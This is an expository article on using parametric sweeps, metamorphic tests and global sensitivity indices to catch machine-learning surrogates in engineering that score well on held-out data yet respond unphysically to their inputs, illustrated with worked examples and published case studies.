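# Robustness and sensitivity analysis as checks on machine-learning surrogates in engineering and physical modelling

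## What is a surrogate, and how can it be accurate for the wrong reasons?

In engineering and physical modelling, a surrogate is a fast model, learned from simulations or measurements, that stands in for a physical system or for the program that simulates it. Engineers use surrogates when direct simulation or testing is too slow or expensive, for example when each candidate design needs a long computer run or a destructive laboratory test. Most surrogates today come from machine learning, which fits regularities in the data whether or not they have a physical cause. A surrogate can therefore predict well but still respond wrongly when someone changes one input. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how the output changes when the inputs change, can expose this fault. Robustness analysis can also expose it, by measuring how much the predictions vary when the inputs contain small errors or the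 model is retrained.

### Emulators and empirical models

A surrogate that copies a simulator is called an emulator, or sometimes a metamodel. It is built by running the slow simulator at a limited number of input settings, then fitting a fast function to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*). Car aerodynamics is a typical use. The simulator solves the equations of air flow around the body and returns the pressure and friction at each point of the surface, which add up to the drag and lift. One high-fidelity run for a full car typically takes thousands of core-hours, according to *Faster by Design* (2026), a paper on surrogates for racing cars. Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, studied neural networks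 trained on 436 simulations of a notchback road car whose shape varies through 16 parameters. Given a new body shape, such a network returns the flow field in milliseconds to seconds.

An empirical model learns from laboratory or field measurements instead of a simulator's output. Concrete strength is the standard teaching example. A widely used dataset, which *FIRE* (2026) includes among its regression problems, covers 1,030 concrete mixes. Each has eight inputs (the amounts of cement, slag, fly ash, water, superplasticizer, coarse aggregate and fine aggregate, and the curing age) and one output, the compressive strength measured in the laboratory. A model fitted to these records estimates the strength of a mix before anyone casts it. Engineers can check the model against Abrams' law, from 1919, which relates higher strength to a lower ratio of water to cement. *A Look into How Machine Learning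 is Reshaping Engineering Models* (2025) explains that excess water evaporates and leaves pores that weaken the concrete.

Some authors use "surrogate" only for emulators. Work on digital twins (software copies of particular machines or structures) commonly uses the word for both kinds, as *Building real-time digital twin instances with Function+Data Flow* (de Conto, Genest and colleagues, 2026) does.

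Someone building an emulator chooses the simulator runs, can spread them evenly over the inputs, and can run the simulator again at any setting that looks doubtful. But *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a review of machine learning in physics, stresses that the emulator also inherits the simulator's errors. Someone fitting an empirical model, by contrast, mostly has to accept the tests that laboratories happened to run.

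### What held-out error measures

The training data are the input-output pairs used to fit the model. Modellers keep some pairs back to test how well the model predicts new cases, and the error on those pairs is the held-out error. A common method is to split the records at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, as *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) did for its strength models. In cross-validation, modellers divide the data into several groups, called folds, and test on each fold in turn after training on the rest.

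Two scores recur throughout the literature. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth, in the units of the output. The coefficient of determination, R², compares that error with the spread of the output itself:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the output)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0.

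Both scores measure performance on data from the same source as the training data. Prediction there is mostly interpolation, meaning that the new case lies among cases the model has already seen. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs, or combinations of inputs, outside those in the training data. The car networks show how large the gap in accuracy between the two can be. Nerrise and colleagues scored them by relative error, where 0 is perfect and predicting zero pressure everywhere scores exactly 1. One network, Transolver, had an error of 0.042 on 48 held-out designs from its own dataset. On a different dataset of road cars its error was 1.020, slightly worse than predicting zero everywhere. That dataset differed in solver version, turbulence model and air speed as well as car shape, and the test cannot separate the effects of these differences. Closeness of shape was a poor guide to error,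 since the same network did better, at 0.794, on a set of simplified square-backed test bodies whose shapes were further from the training cars.

A surrogate can also be extrapolating when its inputs lie within the range of its training data. In *Beyond development*, Zaker Esteghamati, Bean and colleagues (2024) trained and tested surrogates on 3,512 finite-element simulations of the shear strength of slotted steel channels. The two most influential inputs, the thickness of the steel and the length of the slots, occurred in only nine combinations. Under ordinary ten-fold cross-validation, a tuned random forest (an average of many decision trees) had an RMSE of 5,591, against 20,830 for a plain linear model. The researchers then put all runs with the same thickness and slot length into the same fold, so that each model was tested on combinations absent from its training data. The forest's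 RMSE rose to 37,320 and the linear model's to only 26,674. Some of the failures were in the middle of the input range, where an engineer would have expected interpolation to be safe.

The effect of tuning should worry practitioners. The untuned forest had an error of 11,927 in the ordinary test and 27,240 in the grouped test. Tuning more than halved the ordinary error but made the model considerably worse on new combinations. Anyone choosing by the ordinary score would have picked the model that did worst of the four on new combinations.

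A surrogate's error depends on which conditions differ from training as well as on how far they differ. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested large pretrained networks that predict how physical fields evolve, using conditions that departed from the training data in the scale of the dynamics or the complexity of the starting state. Error grew most clearly when the scale of the dynamics changed, while many changes to the starting state alone left the error unchanged or lowered it.

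### Two inputs that move together

An example small enough to solve by hand shows why a good held-out score does not identify a mechanism. Suppose the true law is exactly y = 2·x1, where x1 is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data also contain a second input, x2 = x1 + e, where e is independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.05. This second input has no effect on y, but its correlation with x1 is about 0.999.

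Now suppose that training returns the model

ŷ = 3·x1 − x2

Substituting x2 = x1 + e gives ŷ = 2·x1 − e. The model is off by only e, so its RMSE is 0.05. The variance of y is 4, so R² is 1 − 0.0025/4, or about 0.9994. Few reviewers would question such a model, yet it assigns x2 an effect of −1 when the real effect is zero, and it overstates the effect of x1 by half. Varying each input while holding the other fixed would reveal both errors.

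This model is one of a whole family. Any model of the form

ŷ = 2·x1 + c·(x2 − x1)

has an error of c·e, an RMSE of 0.05 times the size of c, and an R² of 1 − 0.000625·c². As long as c is small, the fit is almost perfect.

| c | Model | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2·x1 (the true law) | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 3·x1 − x2 | 0.05 | 0.9994 |
| 1 | x1 + x2 | 0.05 | 0.9994 |
| 2 | 2·x2 | 0.10 | 0.9975 |
| −5 | 7·x1 − 5·x2 | 0.25 | 0.9844 |

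The model 2·x2 leaves out the only input that matters and still reaches an R² of 0.9975.

If the data were noise-free, a careful comparison would find the true law, because it has the lowest error in the table. But a little measurement noise almost erases the difference. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to y, the true law has an RMSE of 0.500 and 3·x1 − x2 has 0.502. On a test set of 200 cases, the false model then has a lower error than the true one about one time in four. Noise also makes such models likely to arise in the first place. An ordinary least-squares fit to 100 of these noisy cases estimates the coefficient of x2 with a standard error of 1, so an estimate of −1 would be unremarkable. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 10,000 cases, far more than most laboratory databases hold.

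A surrogate can give weight to the wrong input even when the data contain no noise. Many training methods penalise large coefficients to prevent overfitting, and the penalty is smaller for x1 + x2 than for 2·x1, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². The method then splits the effect between the real cause, x1, and the correlated input, x2, with almost no loss of accuracy.

Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem, because x1 and x2 are related in the same way there. Errors grow when the model is used where that relationship no longer holds. If x2 varies independently of x1, the RMSE of 3·x1 − x2 rises from 0.05 to 1.41 and R² falls to about 0.5, even though each input stays within its original range and only the combinations are new.

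Correlations like these are common in engineering data. Some follow from definitions. *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength* (2026) notes that, in a database of 1,204 concrete strength observations, the water-to-binder ratio rises with water content and falls with binder content. Others come from laboratory habits. In pooled shear tests on concrete beams, the average proportion of steel changes with beam depth because no one planned the collection as a whole. A learned link between an input and the output is a spurious dependence if it reflects such a correlation and no physical mechanism.

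*Clever Materials (2026)* tested whether models of material properties could be accurate for reasons unrelated to chemistry. The study first predicted the author, year and journal of each record from the material's chemical descriptors, then used only those predictions to predict the material's properties. These models could match conventional ones that work directly from the chemistry. A plausible explanation is that research groups tend to work on particular families of materials, so the predicted author helps identify the family.

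### Underspecification

Many different models can fit the same data equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition of the effect as many different descriptions with about the same minimum error rate.

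Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and many co-authors used the observation to explain why machine-learning systems fail in use. Their 2020 preprint, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the problem its present name, and the journal version appeared under the same title in 2022. In the paper, a pipeline is the full procedure for training and validating a model. It is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong held-out performance.

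To test for this, the researchers ran one pipeline many times, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights. After confirming that the resulting models scored alike on held-out data, they compared them on stress tests, which use data altered to probe one particular behaviour. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. On ordinary held-out images the copies scored almost the same, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

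The average fell because the copies were trained on clean images and tested on pixelated ones, a mismatch that affected every copy. The spread between copies is a separate failure, called underspecification. The training data did not determine how a copy should treat pixelated images, so that depended on the seed, and scores on clean images could not have identified the better copies.

Another of their cases is closer to the two-variable example. The group built 1,000 models of genetic risk from inputs that nearly duplicated one another, and compared each model's held-out error with its error in a different population. The two errors were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would mean that both errors put the models in the same order.

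None of this work dealt with physical surrogates, and Zaker Esteghamati and colleagues applied the idea to structural engineering. They used data from 164 laboratory tests of reinforced concrete walls to predict drift, the sideways displacement a wall can sustain. Two random forests had nearly the same test R² (0.51 and 0.52), although the only input they shared was the slenderness of the wall. The two forests led to different accounts of which wall details matter. In another comparison, a support vector machine (another standard learning method) predicted more drift as the walls had more of the required transverse reinforcement, whereas a random forest predicted less drift at the higher reinforcement values.

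This evidence is weaker than D'Amour's. The test set is 30% of 164 walls, or about 49, which is too few to rank two models with such close scores, and an R² near 0.5 leaves about half the variance unexplained. The forests also have different inputs, whereas the original definition concerns repeated runs of one pipeline. Still, the models would give a designer opposite advice on reinforcement, and the usual scores do not clearly show which model is better.

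In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on five classification benchmarks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). They measured how many networks came close to the best one, how often those networks disagreed on individual cases, and how far they relied on the same inputs. Changing the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best, but those networks disagreed more. On the tabular benchmarks, it also generally produced the least overlap in the most important inputs. A steady score across a few retrainings is therefore weak evidence that the predictions are steady, and weaker evidence about what they depend on. The benchmarks were spoken letters, handwritten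 digits, waveforms and small pictures, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to physical data. The overlap was also measured with attribution methods, which give only indirect evidence of a network's internal workings.

Engineers often know the sign of an input's effect on a physical system, its limit, or roughly its size, whereas nobody can state from first principles how an image classifier's output should change with each pixel. Engineers can use this knowledge to check two properties of a surrogate that held-out error doesn't measure. The first is whether the output responds to each input as expected from physics, and the second is whether that response holds under small changes to the inputs, the training data, or the training seed.

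## How does a parametric analysis test a surrogate?

A parametric analysis, or sweep, varies one input of a surrogate and holds the others fixed. An engineer then compares the predicted curve with the response expected from physics. A sweep needs no new measurements and takes almost no time, because the surrogate runs so quickly. Most of the effort goes into deciding what the curve should look like.

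### The procedure

Consider a surrogate for the deflection of a simply supported beam with a load at its centre. Its inputs are the load P, the span L, the width b and depth h of the rectangular cross-section, and the stiffness E of the material. For a slender beam, elementary theory gives the mid-span deflection as

δ = P·L³ / (4·E·b·h³)

Nobody needs a surrogate for this problem, but the known answer makes each step easy to follow.

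1. Write down the expected response before plotting anything. Deflection should rise in a straight line with load, starting from zero. It should rise ever more steeply with span, and fall towards zero as the beam gets deeper. People who see the curve first can usually think of a reason for its shape. Note also where the expectation stops holding: in short, deep beams, shear adds to the deflection and the formula gives too low a value.
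2. Choose baseline values for the other inputs. Most analysts take the means or medians of the training data. If the data fall into clusters, a real record is safer, because the average of two clusters may be a combination that nobody has tested.
3. Sweep one input from its smallest to its largest training value, in steps small enough to show kinks. Outside those limits the curve tests extrapolation, so mark them on the plot.
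4. Repeat the sweep at several baselines, since the effect of one input often depends on the others. In the beam, doubling the load doubles the effect of span. Coverage stays thin even so: with five inputs, one baseline gives five lines through a five-dimensional space.
5. Compare the curve with the written expectation. Check its sign, its monotonicity (whether it keeps rising or falling without reversing), its curvature, its values at the limits and, where theory gives a power law, its exponent.
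6. Overlay any measured points whose other inputs lie close to the baseline.

Comparing exponents is the strictest of these tests. If y is proportional to xⁿ, two points on the curve give n = ln(y₂/y₁) / ln(x₂/x₁). Doubling the span of the beam should multiply its deflection by 8. A surrogate that multiplies it by 6 has an exponent of ln 6 / ln 2, or about 2.58, instead of the theoretical 3. Its curve has the right sign, rises throughout and bends the right way, so someone glancing at the plot would miss the error.

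Measured points help to settle disagreements between the surrogate and the expected curve. If the points follow the surrogate and not the expected curve, the expectation may be wrong. If no points lie near the surrogate's curve, the data don't directly support it, whatever its shape.

A parametric analysis can't test a surrogate if nobody knows how the output should respond to the input being varied. *Demystifying and Debunking ML Part 4* (Stitt, Emerson and Gallen, 2026), an article for chemical engineers, describes a model of reactor activity that depended strongly on an impurity. The impurity enters with the feed, but the reaction also produces it, so high levels might speed up the reaction or merely result from it. Only further experiments could distinguish the two. Without them, a sweep of that input would show how the model behaves but not whether that behaviour is physically correct.

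### Sweeping the two-input model

In the two-input example, the surrogate was ŷ = 3·x1 − x2 and the true law was y = 2·x1. Sweeping the inputs gives these changes:

| Change from the baseline | True change in y | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| x2 rises by 1, x1 fixed | 0 | −1 |
| x1 rises by 1, x2 fixed | +2 | +3 |
| both rise by 1 | +2 | +2 |

The model is right only in the last row, which is almost the only kind of change that the held-out data contain.

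The faults a sweep can detect depend on how much the engineer knows beforehand, and an engineer seldom knows the true slope as precisely as this. Someone who knew only that y increases with x1 would see a positive slope of 3 and pass the model. The sweep of x2 would reveal the fault only to someone who had already written down that x2 should have no effect. The alternative model x1 + x2 is even harder to catch, because both of its slopes are positive and modest.

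### Averaging over baselines

With many inputs, comparing sweeps from every baseline becomes laborious, and analysts often average them. A partial dependence curve sets the input of interest to a value, leaves the other inputs as they are in each of N records, and averages the N predictions:

PD(x1) = (1/N) · Σ f(x1, other inputs of record i)

Repeating this for each value of x1 traces the curve. It is the average of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, one for each record. Each ICE curve is an ordinary sweep with a real record as its baseline.

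Averaging ICE curves into a partial dependence curve can hide an input's effect completely. Suppose f = x1·x2, and x2 is +1 in half the records and −1 in the other half. Half of the ICE curves for x1 have a slope of 1 and half have a slope of −1, so the partial dependence curve is flat. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, call this a serious hazard in safety-critical work. They shift all the curves to pass through zero at the centre of the input's range, which makes differences in slope easier to see. They also score each input by how much each of its ICE curves varies, averaged over the curves. In the x1·x2 example, that score is well above zero, while the same measure applied to the partial dependence curve is zero. They tested the score on an analytical function, a wind-turbine fatigue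 problem with five variables and an airfoil problem with nine.

Palar and colleagues assume that the inputs are independent, and warn that both kinds of curve may be misleading when the inputs are dependent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for most emulators, but rarely for a database of laboratory tests.

### Sweeping dimensionless groups

Physical laws often depend on combinations of inputs in which the units cancel. The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere in a steady flow much slower than sound depends only on the Reynolds number, Re = ρ·V·D/μ, where ρ is the fluid's density, V its speed, D the sphere's diameter and μ the fluid's viscosity. One sweep over Re can replace four sweeps over the separate inputs. In theory, the drag coefficient is 24/Re when Re is far below 1, so the surrogate's curve should have an exponent of −1 there.

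If the surrogate takes the four inputs separately, the analysis can also check that the predicted drag coefficient stays the same when the speed is doubled and the diameter halved, since this leaves Re unchanged. A model would probably fail this check if its training data came from laboratories that always tested small spheres in thick liquids, because it could have learned to use diameter as a proxy for viscosity.

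### Two networks for foundation settlement

Shahin, Maier and Jaksa, in *Investigation into the Robustness of Artificial Neural Networks* (2005), used sweeps to separate two networks that ordinary scores could not. Both networks predicted settlement, the distance a building's foundation sinks as its load compresses the soil. The data were 189 field cases of shallow foundations on granular soil, collected from the literature. Each case had five inputs:

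- the width of the footing, B
- the net pressure it applies to the soil, q
- the average blow count, N, from a standard penetration test, in which a crew counts the hammer blows that drive a sampler into the ground (a higher count means less compressible soil)
- the ratio of the footing's length to its width, L/B
- the embedment ratio, Df/B, which is the footing's depth below ground divided by its width

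The researchers held out 20% of the cases. They divided the rest into a set for fitting the network's weights and a set for deciding when to stop training, a standard way to limit overfitting. They redrew the random split until all three sets had similar means, spreads and ranges. The two best networks had two hidden nodes each and differed only in their random starting weights.

| Network | Data | Correlation r | RMSE (mm) | Mean absolute error (mm) |
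|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | fitting | 0.92 | 10.8 | 7.4 |
| Model 1 | stopping | 0.94 | 8.4 | 5.8 |
| Model 1 | held out | 0.88 | 12.9 | 9.8 |
| Model 2 | fitting | 0.94 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| Model 2 | stopping | 0.94 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Model 2 | held out | 0.89 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

Model 2 is slightly better on every held-out score. For the sweeps, Shahin and colleagues fixed four inputs at their training means and moved the fifth from its minimum to its maximum in steps of 5% of the range, which gives 21 synthetic foundations per input. Settlement should increase with width, pressure and L/B, and decrease with blow count and embedment. Model 1's predictions followed all of these trends smoothly. Model 2's curves jumped abruptly in some places and stayed flat in others, which the researchers could not easily justify from the physics of settlement.

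Two of the inputs, L/B and Df/B, are ratios, so a sweep that increases the width B while holding them fixed also makes the footing proportionally longer and deeper. The expected response must therefore describe footings of the same shape at different sizes. An engineer who pictured a wider footing of constant length would expect the wrong curve.

The researchers then examined the networks' weights and found that some of Model 2's were much larger than the rest. Its hidden nodes apply the tanh function, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. A large weight steepens this curve until it is almost a step, which would account for both the flat stretches and the jumps.

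They recommended three routine checks: test the network on independent data whose statistics match those of the training data, look for weights that are out of proportion to the others, and run the parametric sweeps.

The researchers held out only about 38 cases, too few for a difference of 1.1 mm in RMSE to rank the networks. They used one baseline and judged the curves by eye, and two networks are too few to show how often the problem occurs. But one counterexample is enough to support the paper's main claim, that good validation scores do not guarantee sensible behaviour within the training range. The counterexample is also an instance of underspecification, published 15 years before D'Amour and colleagues named the problem.

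### From sweeps to structural validity

Shahin and colleagues cite a similar, earlier parametric study of a neural network, published by Goh in 1995. In the following years, researchers, mainly in hydrology and water engineering, made this check a part of validation.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* (2003), had already shown the need for it on artificial data. They generated a series in which each value depends on only three earlier ones:

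x(t) = 0.3·x(t−1) − 0.6·x(t−4) − 0.5·x(t−9) + noise

A network with only these three inputs had an RMSE of 0.544. Another network, with the previous 15 values as inputs, had an RMSE of 0.542, and plots of the two outputs almost coincided. Yet the larger network's greatest overall weights, about 3.5 each, were on the values 12 and 13 steps back, which have no direct effect. The weights show how the network combines its inputs, but they do not equal slopes because the hidden nodes transform the signal nonlinearly. The weights are therefore less direct evidence than a sweep.

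Kingston, Maier and Lambert turned to real hydrological problems in *Calibration and validation of neural networks to ensure physically plausible hydrological modeling* (2005). They found that a network's errors on training data and on new data revealed little about the relationship it had learned. They then added constraints to the training objective to keep each input's contribution physically plausible, and the constrained network predicted about as well as the unconstrained one. Dawson, Mount and colleagues (2014), in *Sensitivity analysis for comparison, validation and physical-legitimacy of neural network-based hydrological models*, likewise argued that goodness-of-fit scores measure numerical performance but not whether a model reaches its output by physically legitimate means.

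Maier, Humphrey and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models*, which appeared in a journal in 2017, set out three kinds of validity:

- Replicative validity: the model has captured the relationship in its training data. The test is to look for patterns in the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values.
- Predictive validity: the model performs well on independent data from the same range. Held-out error measures this.
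- Structural validity: the model's behaviour is plausible given what is already known about the system.

Maier and colleagues put replicative and predictive validity first for forecasting, and structural validity first when the aim is to understand the system. A forecaster can tolerate some spurious dependence if the correlated inputs will keep moving together, but a designer who changes one input on purpose cannot. Maier and colleagues also caution that the check can identify implausible models but cannot establish that a plausible one has found the correct relationship.

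The free software package validann includes two tests similar to a parametric sweep. The Profile method, which Lek and colleagues introduced in 1995, varies one input while holding all the others at their minimum, then repeats this with the others at their first quartile, median, third quartile and maximum. The second test calculates the gradient of the output with respect to each input. The package also ranks inputs by importance, but Maier and colleagues concluded from earlier comparisons that no ranking method is consistently accurate.

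Humphrey, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond validation*, reported results of these tests on two sets of 75 networks. Each set had 15 network sizes with five random starts per size, and they compared three of the best-predicting networks from each set. One set predicted the turbidity (cloudiness) of treated drinking water from four properties of the raw water and the dose of alum, a chemical that makes particles clump together. It used 162 training samples, with another 40 held out.

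| Hidden nodes | Weights | Held-out RMSE | Held-out R² | Behaviour in the sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99 | 0.29 | 0.81 | contradicts expectations for raw turbidity and alum dose; some negative turbidities |
| 1 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.78 | plausible: turbidity rises with raw turbidity and falls with alum dose |

Negative turbidity is physically impossible, so rejecting a model that predicts it requires no subjective judgement about the shape of a curve. Selecting by held-out error alone would have led to the 14-node network. The one-node network also reproduced a known threshold effect, in which turbidity drops sharply only once the alum dose is high enough.

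The other set forecast salinity in the River Murray in Australia 14 days ahead, and provides weaker evidence. Three networks had nearly equal errors (RMSE of 66.7, 67.1 and 67.6), but only the one with an RMSE of 67.1 ranked the three inputs in the expected order of importance. That order came from an earlier statistical analysis of the river data, not from physics. The two upstream salinities at the top of the ranking also have a correlation of 0.86, so the data provide little evidence about which matters more. Correlations between the inputs complicate the Profile method here too. Salinity falls when flow rises, so setting the other inputs to their maximum together combines high flow with high salinity, a state the river seldom reaches.

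### Metamorphic testing

Software testers often face programs whose correct output nobody knows. One way to test them is metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives the example sin(x) = sin(π − x). A tester who does not know the sine of 1.2 can run the program at 1.2 and at π − 1.2, and any difference beyond rounding error means the program is wrong. The survey also covers the use of such relations to test learned models.

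A metamorphic relation for a model f has three parts:

- a transformation T, which turns an input x into a new input x′ = T(x)
- a condition V, which states the inputs for which the relation applies
- a required relation R between the two outputs

The test passes at x if V holds and f(x) and f(x′) satisfy R. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) calls x the source test case and x′ the follow-up. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) defines the relation so that it must hold whenever the program is correct on all the inputs involved. A violation therefore proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one. Two wrong outputs can still satisfy the relation, so a pass doesn't prove that either is correct.

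A sweep is a series of such tests. The transformation T adds a fixed step to one input and leaves the others unchanged, and the relation R is the expected response. If the output should rise, R is f(x′) ≥ f(x). If it should not change, R is f(x′) = f(x). For a power law with exponent n, T instead doubles the input, and R is f(x′) = 2ⁿ·f(x). Each sweep by Shahin and colleagues has 21 points, so it contains 20 tests between neighbouring points.

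In the two-input model, suppose T raises x2 by 1 and R requires equal outputs. The source input (0, 0) gives 0 and the follow-up input (0, 1) gives −1, so the test fails. In this case, comparison with the true law shows that the follow-up output is the wrong one.

Metamorphic tests can also change several inputs at once, as in the Reynolds-number check, or reflect and rotate a whole flow field. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes basing such tests on the symmetries of the physical system, because ocean modellers often have no exact result to compare against. Hydrologists raise the temperatures throughout a record and check the predicted streamflow. A program can run these tests on thousands of records and count the failures, but the count does not show the shape of the response, which a plotted sweep does.

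The condition V needs care, because a computer will apply a transformation whether or not it makes physical sense. In the beam example, doubling the span multiplies the deflection by 8 only if the beam is slender. *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* (2026) proposes checking that each candidate relation is physically valid before using it, and takes flow past a cylinder as its case study. Besides pass and fail, its verdicts include "out of relation domain", "numerical tolerance issue" and "inconclusive", so that a badly chosen test or a rounding error doesn't count against the surrogate.

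### What current guidance requires

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, offer 16 recommendations for machine-learning models of physical systems. Three bear on these checks:

- Recommendation 8 concerns validation against the model's purpose. For models meant to explain a system, it includes measuring physical fidelity, such as whether the model respects conservation laws.
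- Recommendation 12 is to quantify the model's sensitivity. Despite the name, this means sensitivity to training choices such as the random starting weights, not to the physical inputs.
- Recommendation 16 is to explain how the model makes its predictions. The discussion cites earlier advice to test robustness to changes in the inputs, and to check that predicted changes match the behaviour of the real system.

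The last of these comes closest to a parametric analysis, but it appears as supporting discussion, with no procedure and no pass mark.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item reporting checklist for any science that relies on machine learning. Item 6c calls for a justification that each input is legitimate for the task, to catch inputs that stand in for the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure. Item 8a calls for evidence that the findings hold beyond the sample, and the guidance lists shortcut learning, a model's reliance on incidental features of the data, as one threat. Item 8b covers where researchers do not expect their findings to hold. No item requires reporting how the output responds to a change in one input, so a researcher could complete the whole checklist for a surrogate without running a sweep.

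## What do global sensitivity indices add?

A sweep changes one input at a time, so it can miss an effect that appears only when two inputs change together. If both inputs in the earlier example, y = x1·x2, now range from −1 to 1, sweeping either input with the other held at its midpoint, 0, gives a flat line, although together the two inputs produce all the variation in y.

Sweeping from other baselines would reveal the interaction here, but with many inputs a few baselines cover very little of the input space. If every input runs from −1 to 1, all sweeps through the centre lie inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube of possible inputs. This ball fills 79% of the cube with two inputs, where it is a circle in a square, but only 0.25% with ten.

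Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole ranges and measures how much of the output's variation comes from each one. It gives each input a few numbers, called indices, which an engineer can compare with the simulator's indices or with what physics predicts.

### Morris screening

The statistician Max Morris published one of the earliest global methods in 1991. The analyst picks a random starting point x, raises input i by a small step δ, and calculates the elementary effect:

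EE_i = [f(x with x_i raised by δ) − f(x)] / δ

After repeating this at n random points, often about five, the analyst summarises each input with two numbers:

- μ*, the average size of its elementary effects, ignoring their signs. It measures overall influence.
- σ, the standard deviation of its elementary effects. A large σ means that the effect differs from place to place, because the response is curved or because the input interacts with others.

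The method needs n(d+1) runs for d inputs and n starting points, so ten inputs and five starting points take 55 runs. Analysts mostly use it to discard unimportant inputs before a more computationally demanding analysis. The survey by Palar and colleagues gives the formula for σ without subtracting the average effect. That version would give a large σ to an input with a linear effect, so anyone programming the method should use the ordinary standard deviation.

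### First-order and total Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices take their name from the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol', and they divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var( E[y | x_i] ) / Var(y)

Here E[y | x_i] is the average output when x_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. If the inputs are independent, this average as a function of x_i is the partial dependence curve, so S_i is the variance of that curve divided by the total variance of the output.

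The total index reverses the roles:

S_Ti = E[ Var(y | all inputs except x_i) ] / Var(y)

The total-order index S_Ti measures how much the output still varies with x_i when all other inputs are fixed, averaged over the possible values of those inputs. It therefore includes the input's own effect and all its interactions. With three inputs, S_T1 = S_1 + S_12 + S_13 + S_123, where S_12 is the share of output variance due to the interaction between x_1 and x_2.

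The gap between an input's total and first-order indices measures how much of its influence comes from interactions. For y = x1·x2 with independent, zero-mean inputs, both first-order indices are 0 and both total indices are 1. The first-order indices add up to 1 only if there are no interactions, and the total indices add up to 1 or more. These sums hold only for independent inputs. Correlated inputs make the indices harder to define and interpret.

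### What the indices cost

Analysts usually estimate both indices with a "pick-freeze" scheme, which reuses runs:

1. Draw two random tables, A and B. Each has N rows, one for each run, and d columns, one for each input.
2. For each input i, make a table A_i by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of every table. A and B take N runs each and the d mixed tables take N runs each, so the total is N(d+2).
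4. Estimate the indices by summing over the rows:

S_Ti ≈ (1/2N) · Σ [f(A) − f(A_i)]² / Var(y)

S_i ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(B) · [f(A_i) − f(A)] / Var(y)

Matching rows of A and A_i differ only in input i, so the squared difference between their outputs measures the effect of changing that input alone. Matching rows of B and A_i share only input i, so any relationship between their outputs must come from that input.

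In the learned model ŷ = 3·x1 − x2, suppose a row of A is (0.5, −1) and the same row of B is (−0.2, 0.4). The mixed row for x1 is (−0.2, −1). The model's output is 2.5 for the row of A and 0.4 for the mixed row, and half the squared difference is about 2.2. Over many rows, half the squared difference averages 9 if both inputs have a variance of 1.

Someone who wants only the total indices can skip the runs on B, which leaves N(d+1) runs by the count in Aufiero and Janson (2022), *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate*.

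Many simulators are too slow to run as many times as sensitivity indices require. Robbe, Blondel and colleagues (2023), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of a Coupled Multiphysics Model to Predict Surface Evolution*, studied how helium from a fusion plasma damages a tungsten reactor wall. Their coupled simulation had 15 uncertain inputs and took 47 hours per run on average. With a base sample size of N = 1,000, the pick-freeze scheme would need 17,000 runs, or about 91 years of computing. Instead, they ran the simulation 531 times to train and test a surrogate, then calculated the indices from the surrogate.

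### The two-input example

If x1 and x2 vary independently with equal variance, the variance of a·x1 + b·x2 is proportional to a² + b². Because the inputs don't interact, each input's first-order and total indices are equal. They are a²/(a² + b²) for x1 and b²/(a² + b²) for x2.

| Model | Index of x1 | Index of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 (the true law) | 1 | 0 |
| 3·x1 − x2 (the learned model) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
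| 3·x1 + x2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2·x2 | 0 | 1 |

The indices expose x1 + x2, which sweeps can miss, because an engineer who expects x1 to dominate would question two equal indices. The learned model, 3·x1 − x2, is easier to miss because the indices scale with the squares of the coefficients. The coefficient of x2 is a third as large as that of x1, but its index is only a ninth as large. A spurious dependence can therefore look minor in a table of indices and still matter to a designer who changes that input.

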